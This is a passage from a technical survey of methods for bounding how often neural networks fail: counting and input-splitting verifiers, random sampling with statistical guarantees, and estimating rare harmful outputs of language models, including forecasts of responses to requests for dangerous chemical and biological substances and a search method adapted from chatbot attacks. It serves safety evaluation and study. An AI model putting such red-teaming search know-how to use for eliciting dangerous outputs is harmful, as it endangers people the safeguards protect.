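With d inputs, halving every side of a box produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes. The ones that stay undecided are those that the boundary between safe and failing inputs passes through. This boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it typically passes through about 2ᵈ⁻¹ of the smaller boxes.

Shrinking the gap between the bounds about a thousandfold takes ten rounds of halving. This leaves around a thousand (2¹⁰) undecided boxes with two inputs, and around a trillion (2⁴⁰) with five. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the number of undecided boxes has more than 2,300 digits.

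These figures assume that the boundary depends on every input and that we split the space without checking where splits are needed. A good tool splits only along the inputs that matter and leaves large safe areas whole, which can save a lot of work. A faster verifier also helps (the 24-hour timeouts came from a 2018 verifier), but neither improvement removes the exponential growth in the worst case.

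### One random path through the splits

To avoid exploring all the boxes, Marzari and colleagues follow a single random path through them. Their method, CountingProVe, works like this:

1. Sample the current region for failing inputs, and find their median value along one of the input dimensions.
2. Cut the region there, so that about half of the failing inputs lie on each side.
3. Flip a coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
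4. After s cuts, when the region is small enough, count its failing inputs exactly.
5. Express that count as a share of the original region. Multiply it by 2ˢ to make up for the discarded halves, then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

The method does this t times and reports the lowest of the t estimates as a lower bound on the violation rate.

This example makes one cut on the narrow network and ignores the safety margin for now. A cut at the failing triangle's median, x₁ ≈ 0.971, leaves a failing area of 0.25% of the square on each side, so doubling gives the correct 0.5% whichever side is chosen by coin flip. A worse cut, at x₁ = 0.95, leaves 0.125% on the left and 0.375% on the right, so the estimate is either 0.25% or 0.75%. The second is too high, but the two still average 0.5%.

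The proof uses the fact that, before the safety margin is applied, the estimate is correct on average, however unevenly the cuts divide the failing inputs. Each failing input survives a coin flip with probability 1/2, so it survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s), and multiplying by 2ˢ cancels this factor exactly. With the safety margin, the mean of one estimate is therefore 2^(−β) · v, where v is the true violation rate.

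Markov's inequality does the rest. It states that a quantity that is never negative reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. An estimate above v is more than 2^β times the mean, so

Pr(one estimate > v) ≤ 2^(−β)

The lowest of t independent estimates is above v only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). The lower bound is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

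For an upper bound, they run the same method on the inputs that don't fail and subtract the result from 100%. They chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, so each bound is wrong with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Both bounds hold with probability at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% they state for the interval.

Bad cuts or a large β make the interval wider but don't invalidate it. A large β also needs fewer repetitions. For one two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, the standard settings gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, the method took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%.

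CountingProVe took about two hours on the five-input networks that the exact algorithm could not solve, and gave intervals 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points wide. On a network with ten inputs, it took five hours and gave an interval from 74.25% to 77.23%.

### How often the ACAS Xu networks fail

Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Marzari and colleagues list 34 of the 45 networks as violating it and ran CountingProVe on each, which took about four hours per network. They highlight five of them. The two numbers in a network's name stand for its previous advisory and its time setting:

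| Network | Violation rate at least | Violation rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% | 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% | 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% | 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% | 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% | 5.22% |

These bounds are much more informative than 34 verdicts of "violated". Network 2.7 fails on at least one input in 43, so its counterexamples are not isolated, but it is correct on at least 94.78% of the region.

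The intervals can't be used to rank the networks, though, because all five overlap. All 34 intervals in the full results contain 2.4%, so every network could fail equally often. An engineer who wanted to retrain the worst network first would need narrower intervals.

Much of the width comes from the safety margin. With β = 0.02, the method multiplies its estimate of the safe share by about 0.986, so even a flawless network will usually get an upper bound of 1.4% or more. On property 3, which all five tested networks satisfy, the upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%. Making β ten times smaller would take ten times as many repetitions for the same confidence, or roughly 40 hours per network.

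The list of 34 also seems to contain a mistake. The interval for network 3.3 starts at 0%, and when they ran α,β-CROWN on that network, it proved that there was no counterexample. (Katz and colleagues had originally found counterexamples in 35 networks.)

### Mapping the inputs behind an output

A percentage doesn't show an engineer where a network fails. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) approximate the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output, called its preimage. Finding the exact preimage takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so they build an under-approximation, a collection of flat-sided shapes called polytopes that provably lie inside the preimage but may not cover all of it.

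The shapes come from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. ReLU(z) is never below z, so the narrow network's output is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 everywhere on the square. The output is therefore positive wherever that expression is positive, which proves that the entire triangle fails. Square boxes only get closer to the diagonal as they are split further. Larger networks have looser linear bounds, so the method splits the region and computes new bounds for each part.

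A split can halve the range of an input or divide the region by whether one neuron is active. Zhang and colleagues choose the input split that adds the most proved volume, or the neuron split that divides the region most evenly. They also tune the slopes of the linear bounds to make the proved shapes as large as possible. They use volume estimates from random samples only to guide this search. Each shape has its own proof, and they calculate the exact volume before declaring that a network meets a required percentage.

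One test network classifies points by which of four parking spaces they belong to. Two polygons were enough to prove, in about a second, that the network is right on at least 95.2% of the square that makes up the first space. Another test used VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises on climbing and descending. For encounters in which "clear of conflict" is the correct advice, six polytopes were enough to prove, in under six seconds, that the VCAS network gives this advice in at least 90.8% of them.

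In another comparison on nine VCAS networks, an exact method took about an hour and three quarters per network and needed 131 polytopes on average. The approximation took 11 seconds, used 12 polytopes, and covered about 91% of the preimage.

Having the shapes allows several things that a single number doesn't:

- An engineer can test whether a new input lies in the proved region by checking a few inequalities.
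- If the expected inputs change, the engineer can reweight the shapes without proving anything again.
- If the shapes cover failing inputs, a system can block the network's action there, or developers can add those inputs to the training data. Marzari and colleagues suggest both.

The method also gives partial results where a yes-or-no verifier gives none. Zhang and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network with six layers of 100 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The yes-or-no verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. In three seconds, the preimage method found two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the neighbourhood, based on sampling. This doesn't prove local robustness, because a counterexample could still lie in a region too small for the samples to hit.

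Coverage fell with larger changes. At 0.08, 522 polytopes covered 75% of the correctly classified inputs. At 0.09, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5%. These percentages are estimates too, because nobody can calculate the exact volumes of such shapes in 784 dimensions.

### Weighting the boxes by probability

So far every input has counted equally. Splitting works just as well with other weightings, provided that we can calculate the probability of each box. The earlier weighting spread 90% of the narrow network's inputs evenly over the corner square, which raised the violation rate to 45%. With the same boxes and proofs as before, the first round of cuts leaves that whole square undecided, so the bounds are 0% and 90%. The second round proves that a quarter of the square is safe and a quarter fails, which narrows the bounds to 22.5% and 67.5%.

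Verifiers of this kind usually check whether a probability meets a threshold, such as whether the output is right with a probability of at least 95%. This can be much easier than finding the probability itself. Bounds of 96% and 100% are enough to show that the threshold is met, even though the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

### PROVEN: a single linear bound

An early method avoids splitting altogether. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the linear lower bound that a worst-case verifier computes for the margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's:

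margin ≥ A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + Aₙxₙ + d

If the right-hand side is positive, the rival loses. The probability that the margin is positive is therefore at least the probability that this weighted sum is positive, which is much easier to work out. For Gaussian noise, the weighted sum is Gaussian as well, so there is a formula. For independent noise of at most ε per pixel, symmetric around zero, they use Hoeffding's inequality:

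Pr(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−m² / (2ε²(A₁² + … + Aₙ²)))

Here m is the value of the linear bound at the original image, and it has to be positive.

A worst-case proof has to allow for every pixel changing in the most harmful direction at once, but random changes mostly cancel out. If all 784 pixels of a digit had equal weight and the linear bound stayed the same, a guarantee covering 99.99% of random changes would allow about 6.5 times as much change per pixel as a worst-case proof.

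The actual gains were much smaller. In the best case, a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, the certified change per pixel rose by 78.9%, from 0.0275 to 0.0491. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, it rose by 10.6%. The gains are limited because the linear bound has to hold for every input within the budget, so it gets looser as the budget grows. Lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raised the small network's figure only from 0.0491 to 0.0531, because the bound is nearly useless by that point.

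PROVEN takes hardly any longer than the worst-case calculation it builds on. It is sound but incomplete, because it cannot tighten a bound that is too loose.

### Splitting the likeliest boxes first

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines linear bounds with repeated splitting of the input space into boxes. Its algorithm, PV, always works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because deciding these narrows the probability bounds the most. It processes many boxes at once on a GPU.

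For each box, PV must choose which input to cut. One rule is to cut the input with the widest range. Another, which usually works better in practice, uses quick interval arithmetic to predict which cut would improve the bounds most. PV can also handle unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones. It cuts these first at zero and then at points twice as far out each time, until the region beyond the cuts is too improbable to matter.

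There must be a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Many distributions have one, including mixtures and networks of dependent variables. Correlated Gaussian inputs don't qualify directly, but they can be replaced by independent ones if a linear layer is added in front of the network.

PV can combine several probabilities in one requirement, which makes it useful for checking fairness. One common standard, demographic parity, requires a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Suppose the bounds after a few rounds are 35–50% for the disadvantaged group and 45–55% for the advantaged group. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.11, so PV keeps splitting. If the bounds narrow to 42–44% and 48–50%, the ratio is at least 42/50 = 0.84, which proves the requirement.

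Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound. Unlike CountingProVe, it cannot give a wrong answer by chance, although they leave rounding errors in the probability calculations to future work. With a suitable splitting rule, it is also complete except in borderline cases. For example, the bounds on the narrow network's violation rate approach 0.5% from both sides without ever reaching it, so the algorithm never determines whether the rate is at most 0.5%. It can determine whether the rate is at most 0.51%.

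In a study of ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool called SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. PV also took under a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare, an older fairness verifier, could not solve in 15 minutes.

### Splitting on neurons

PV still has to split the input space, which is infeasible for most images. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead, as the leading worst-case verifiers do.

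Suppose the network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) should output at most 0.5 on the unit square. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives two triangles. In the first, y = x₁ − x₂, so the network fails where x₁ − x₂ is above 0.5, which is 12.5% of the square. The second triangle mirrors the first, so a single split gives the exact violation rate of 25%. Splitting the square into boxes could never give the exact rate, because the boundaries of the failing regions run diagonally.

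The number of cases now depends on how many neurons are unstable, not on how many values the input has. When the noise is small, most neurons are stable, even if the input is a photograph with thousands of values. For each case, BaB-prob uses linear bounds to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of a good output. It adds these up over all the cases, then splits the case with the widest gap between its two bounds.

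The method has two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first goes through the network in order, so the bounds on the next neuron to split are always exact. The second picks the neuron expected to improve the output bound the most, but skips neurons whose own bounds are too loose.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but their experiments don't fully achieve this guarantee. Splitting on neurons reduces the number of pieces, but the pieces are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are hard to calculate in many dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their verdicts are therefore not certain, though they report confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved.

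They compared the methods on networks with Gaussian noise. Each problem asked whether the output was right with a probability of at least 95%, and each method had 120 seconds. For the image classifiers in the table, "right" meant only that the correct class beat one randomly chosen rival. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average time:

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, by improvement |
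|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% (0.03 s) | 92.5% (15 s) | 48.4% (64 s) | 47.9% (66 s) |
| safeNLP sentence classifier | 30 | 35.3% (0.01 s) | 41.5% (74 s) | 99.1% (3 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70.0% (0.02 s) | 33.3% (80 s) | 100% (0.3 s) | 100% (0.3 s) |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 6.7% (0.05 s) | 6.7% (112 s) | 56.7% (65 s) | 20.0% (103 s) |
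| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3.3% (0.05 s) | 0% (120 s) | 13.3% (108 s) | 33.3% (85 s) |

Splitting inputs is clearly better for ACAS Xu, which has only five, while images clearly favor splitting on neurons. But having few inputs doesn't always make splitting them the better choice. On a set of control tasks with two to five inputs, both versions of BaB-prob solved everything and PV solved 91.7%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PV, which relies on processing very many boxes in parallel but handled only four or eight at a time in these tests.

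Neuron splitting is also harder on large networks, because deeper networks have more unstable neurons and therefore more cases. On the largest CIFAR-10 network in the table, which has 32 channels per layer, the better version of BaB-prob failed on two thirds of the problems.

### Using samples to decide where to cut

For networks with few inputs, the remaining question is how to choose better cuts. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the boundary between safe and failing inputs before cutting. They run the network on random points and mostly keep those with outputs close to the boundary. They then fit a regression tree, a model that predicts a value by applying a series of tests, such as whether x₁ is above 0.9. Each test is a cut, so the tree divides the region into boxes that tend to follow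 the boundary.

A standard verifier then tries to prove each box safe or failing. The method repeats this process on the undecided box with the highest probability. As with the preimage method, unlucky samples can cause poor cuts but not wrong bounds, so the method is sound. In principle, it can make the gap between the bounds as small as the user wants.

Li and colleagues tested the method on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks, using Gaussian inputs. The bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only on ReLU networks, produced wider gaps and took longer on all nine.

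These intervals separate some of the networks. Network 1.6 fails with a probability of at most 1.5%, and network 3.1 with a probability of at least 2.8%, so network 3.1 fails more often under this distribution. Li and colleagues describe a failure as "clear of conflict" getting the lowest score, whereas property 2 forbids the highest. Their failure rates are similar to those from CountingProVe, so they probably tested the usual version and described it wrongly.

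They also report that plain branch and bound, which they attribute to Boetius and colleagues, ran for more than two hours on each network without finishing. This is consistent with PV's much shorter times elsewhere, because their version always halves the widest input instead of using PV's better splitting rule, and it had to find a narrow interval rather than answer a threshold question.

More inputs again made the problem much harder. A controller for landing a rocket has nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons. On four combinations of network and property, the share of probability left undecided ranged from 8% to 65%. The method stopped once no undecided box held more than 0.1% of the probability, which took at most 34 seconds. In the 65% case, more than 650 undecided boxes must have remained, and narrowing the bounds further would mean splitting each of them in nine dimensions.

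## Estimates from random sampling

Splitting the input space can take hours because a verifier has to prove a result for every piece. A much simpler approach is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each and count the failures. If 50 of 10,000 draws fail, the estimated violation rate is 0.5%.

Random sampling uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any design and almost any size. It also works for any weighting of the inputs that a program can sample from. But a sample of ordinary size usually misses rare failures.

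### The margin of error

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off an estimate is likely to be. If p is the true violation rate and p̂ is the share of N independent draws that fail, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence. A thousand draws give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a million give 0.14. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many draws.

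The formula for the margin doesn't include the number of values in each input, so a million draws give the same margin for a network that takes two values as for one that takes photographs with 3,072 values. In a splitting method, by contrast, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of values.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the draws, so it gives a wider margin of error than necessary when failures are rare. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. The narrow network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), fails on 0.5% of the unit square. With a million draws, the margin of error at 99% confidence is 0.16 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.02 by Bernstein's. The variance isn't known in advance, but an exact calculation with the binomial distribution doesn't need it and gives a similarly narrow interval.

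*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, but in a method like PROVEN, which applies the inequality to linear bounds instead of samples. The goal is to certify that a compressed network usually stays close to the original. In the paper's small example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for at least 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's for at least 23.6%. Because the example has only one input variable, we can also calculate the share directly from the same linear bounds, which gives at least 77.8%, far more than either inequality guarantees.

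If N random draws produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance that all N draws pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. For example, 3,000 draws without a failure put the rate below 0.1%.

On the narrow network, 100 draws all miss the failing corner 61% of the time. The rule then gives a correct upper bound of 3% on the share of inputs that fail, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network never fails. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing the corner is 0.7%.

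### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called PROVERO for this. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ, and the method comes with this guarantee:

- If the rate is at most θ, the answer is "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
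- If the rate is above θ + η, the answer is "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either answer is acceptable in between, so a "yes" only supports the claim that the rate is at most θ + η.

Distinguishing two similar rates takes many more runs than distinguishing two very different ones. By the paper's formula, with δ = 1%, a test needs about 4.6 million runs to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 10.1%, but only about 870 to distinguish 15% from 25%. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test gives a clear answer. If none does, it tests θ against θ + η directly. It divides δ among the tests, so the chance that any of them gives a wrong answer is at most δ.

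If the threshold is 10%, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 runs. The team's baseline, which fixes the sample size without using the threshold, needs 55 million runs, which take more than 1,000 hours of GPU time on one large image classifier.

The tests of PROVERO covered 38 networks. Of these, 33 classify handwritten digits and have up to about 90,000 hidden units, and the other five are photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO took about 30 seconds per image on the digit networks. On the photograph classifier VGG16, with a threshold of 0.1%, it ran the network about 658,000 times per image, which took roughly half an hour. It left fewer than 5% of the digit cases and 2% of the photograph cases undecided. NPAQ, which counts failing inputs of binarized networks, couldn't handle any of the 38 networks.

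Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer runs than the baseline on the digit networks, with θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%. The ratio is large mainly because the baseline needs so many runs. PROVERO's median was 83,121 runs, almost exactly what the formulas give when no early test settles the question. Running only the direct test would have taken about 19,000. The early tests reduce the number of runs when a network fails far more often than the threshold allows, but add to it when the network passes.

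When pixel values could change by more than 0.05, the worst-case verifier ERAN was inconclusive for over half of the images, while PROVERO still gave an answer in more than 95% of its cases. But a proof from ERAN means that no neighbour of an image fails, whereas a "yes" from PROVERO at these settings allows up to 0.11% of them to fail. For an image with 784 pixels, that can still be an enormous number of counterexamples.

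For each image, the team also looked for the largest perturbation budget at which PROVERO still returned "yes" at a threshold of 0.1%. Across images, this budget had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest budget at which a gradient attack succeeded. Random sampling can therefore help identify which images are easier to attack, but the correlation doesn't give the budget at which an attack will succeed.

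### Multilevel splitting: reaching rare failures in steps

If a network fails on one input in ten billion, plain sampling would need tens of billions of runs to find a few failures. Webb and colleagues instead adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones. The technique comes from a 1951 paper on particle transmission.

It needs a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to failing, with s(x) ≥ 0 for a failure. For the narrow network, x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 will do. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, the method works like this:

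1. Draw 10,000 inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that a tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply together the shares that survived.

On the narrow network, a tenth of the square has x₁ + x₂ above 1.553. A tenth of that region has a sum above 1.859, and half of that smaller region has a sum above 1.9. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. If each level keeps a tenth of the previous one, estimating a failure rate of one in ten billion would take ten levels.

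Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties to check, and exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Multilevel splitting found one for each of the 172, typically in three seconds instead of three minutes. They also ran it on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

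In another test, they tracked a digit classifier's violation rate while a training method made it more robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1. The rate also fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds. The training method can also produce proofs of robustness, but it ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it couldn't have revealed this.

Unlike plain sampling, this method has no formula like Hoeffding's to limit its error on a new network. Its estimate is correct on average only if the random steps spread the copies perfectly over the surviving region, which doesn't happen in practice. Still, its estimates matched those from plain sampling well wherever both methods were feasible.

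The method can also miss a failing region if the score doesn't lead towards it. If a tiny failing patch is surrounded by inputs with very low scores, every copy will move towards higher scores elsewhere unless an early draw lands in the patch. Webb and colleagues stop the search and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a reported zero doesn't prove that the property holds. An estimate above zero does prove that the property fails, because the method has found a counterexample.

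### Conformal guarantees in verification tools

Verification tools have also started to use sampling. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, normally calculates a set that contains every output the network can produce for a given input region. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new mode for networks too large for this calculation. The mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones.

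The tool trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then draws fresh inputs and measures how far the simpler model's outputs are from the network's. It finds an error bound that holds for nearly all of these inputs and enlarges the simpler model's output set by that amount. The enlarged set should contain nearly all of the network's outputs. If it doesn't overlap with the bad outputs, the tool reports that the property holds.

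A verdict of "holds" means, with at least 99.9% confidence over the random choice of sample, that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. The violation rate is the chance that a new input gives an output outside the set. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample and gives no protection against someone who picks the input. The tool reports the result as UNSAT, the same word it uses for a real proof, so a reader has to check which mode produced it.

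Tumlin and colleagues ran this mode on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures. They checked three of a benchmark's 72 properties, and all three passed. Each check took 111 to 132 seconds and used 9,230 samples to measure the imitation's error.

Plain sampling would have been enough to check a single property. About 6,900 random draws without a failure also show with 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, and they don't require a second model. The conformal method is more useful when the network is one part of a larger system, because later steps of the analysis can start from its output set.

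### Does counting add anything?

Sampling is simple, and the ACAS Xu results raise the question of why anyone would count instead. Marzari and colleagues spent about four hours on each network, and the intervals they highlight are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide. A million random draws give a margin of ±0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence, and a computer can run a network of that size a million times in seconds.

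Their intervals can also be wrong by chance, so they are no more certain. All 34 intervals contain 2.4%. If the true rates are near that value, the binomial margin for a million random draws is only ±0.04 percentage points, so sampling could rank many of the networks that four hours of counting could not separate.

In their 2019 paper on NPAQ, Baluta and colleagues argue that sampling-based approaches don't provide sound guarantees, because approximate counting almost certainly can't be done quickly, even with randomized methods.

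The hardness result is right, but the conclusion is too broad, because Hoeffding's inequality still limits the absolute error of a sampling estimate for every network. Sampling can't guarantee the relative error, such as "within a factor of 1.8 of the true count", because a network could fail on exactly one of 2⁹⁶ inputs, and no feasible sample would find it. NPAQ does guarantee the relative error, but it may not finish in a reasonable time.

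The stronger guarantee was hardly necessary for NPAQ's experiments. The average shares of failing inputs in the pixel experiments ranged from 10% to 39%. For a share of 10%, an estimate from a hundred random draws is within a factor of 1.8 of the true share more than 90% of the time, while NPAQ's guarantee of the same accuracy holds with a probability of only 80%. The smallest share in the trigger experiments was 0.15%, for which about 3,400 draws would meet NPAQ's standard. Sampling is practical even with 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, because each draw requires only 96 random bits. Only one published share looks too small to estimate by sampling, a figure in the census experiment that the table gives as 0.00%.

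Baluta and colleagues also point out that some questions take an enormous number of samples to answer, such as whether two networks have similar output distributions when each is sampled separately. Estimating how often two networks disagree on the same input is easy with ordinary sampling. Three of the five NPAQ authors later built PROVERO, which relies entirely on sampling.

Counting still has advantages over sampling, most clearly when failures are rare. In the region where VerQ2 found that about one input in 8 million fails, a million random draws have an 88% chance of missing every failure. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% of its true value, at 95% confidence, takes a sample with about 384 failures. That requires about 77,000 draws on the narrow network but about 3 billion in VerQ2's region, more than the number of inputs there.

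When the failure rate is well above zero, the lack of complete certainty matters less than it might seem, because raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999999% only doubles the margin of error. But sampling, unlike a proof, cannot show that the rate is exactly zero.

Methods that split the input space also map whole failing regions, while a sample gives only a list of failing points. Sampling is the better choice when the violation rate is a few per cent and the location of the failures does not matter.

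### Rare outputs of language models

Verifiers can't yet prove input-output properties of a whole large language model, so estimates are the main option. The failures that matter most are often very rare, but a popular model answers so many requests that rare failures still happen. If each of a million independent requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

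Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) to three small models with one, two and four layers. The sequences came from eight sources, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token next. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

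One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from places where failure is more likely and then corrects the estimate for this bias. On the narrow network, we could draw only from the corner square where both inputs are above 0.9. Half of those draws fail, and the corner is 1% of the whole square, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%. In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is the new one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x).

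Two methods for the language models use gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One adjusts each position separately, and it worked best on the smaller models. The other uses a search adapted from an algorithm for attacking chatbots. It changes one token at a time while taking the whole sequence into account, and it worked better on the larger models.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. The probability of each output is still easy to estimate, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

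Their alternative therefore estimates the probability from the model's internal values, called activations. It splits each recorded list of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into more than four billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of those would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true of real activations. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

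The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that sample, so the "true" values for the rarest tokens are rough. The task is also far from a real safety problem, because dangerous behaviour usually takes many tokens and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

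In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The score becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. The score also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty for an estimate ten times too low is 6.7 points, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

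Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting to activations instead of input text, so that the random steps can be small and smooth. When the score penalized both errors about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the method that recombines activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The new method explores an approximate model of the activations, so errors in that model limit its accuracy.

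*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies longer outputs instead of single tokens. A language model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. The paper treats this as a random process in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The rare event is a sequence of tokens that the model generates rather than an input that it receives.

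The ideal guide for such a search would be the probability, at each point in an unfinished answer, that the answer will end in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the number the researcher wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it is also difficult, because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

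In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once and regularly shift computation towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to reach the event, judging by the model's internal activations. This method doesn't require training a guide. They report more efficient and more reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large modern models.

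### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst request will be after release, when the model receives far more requests than anyone could test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a small test set. They measure the probability, however small, that the model shows a certain behaviour on each test request, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the set gets larger.

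The growth tends to follow a pattern in which the probability's exponent shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold step in rarity. Suppose the top 1 in 100 requests have a probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third at each step, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least about 0.2%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect this pattern. In practice, the trend is fitted to the ten highest values in the test set.

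The researchers tested the forecasts on 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over a wider range of settings, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the highest few.

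To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. The forecasts also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test set, and Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network, but these forecasts depend on the trend continuing beyond the data.

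## Whether a small failing share protects against an attacker who searches

A random sample can show that a network fails on only about one input in a thousand, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. If the attacker can alter an input, their success depends on how far a typical input lies from the nearest failing one. When each input consists of thousands of numbers, that distance can be very short even if failures are rare.

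### A straight boundary in 3,072 dimensions

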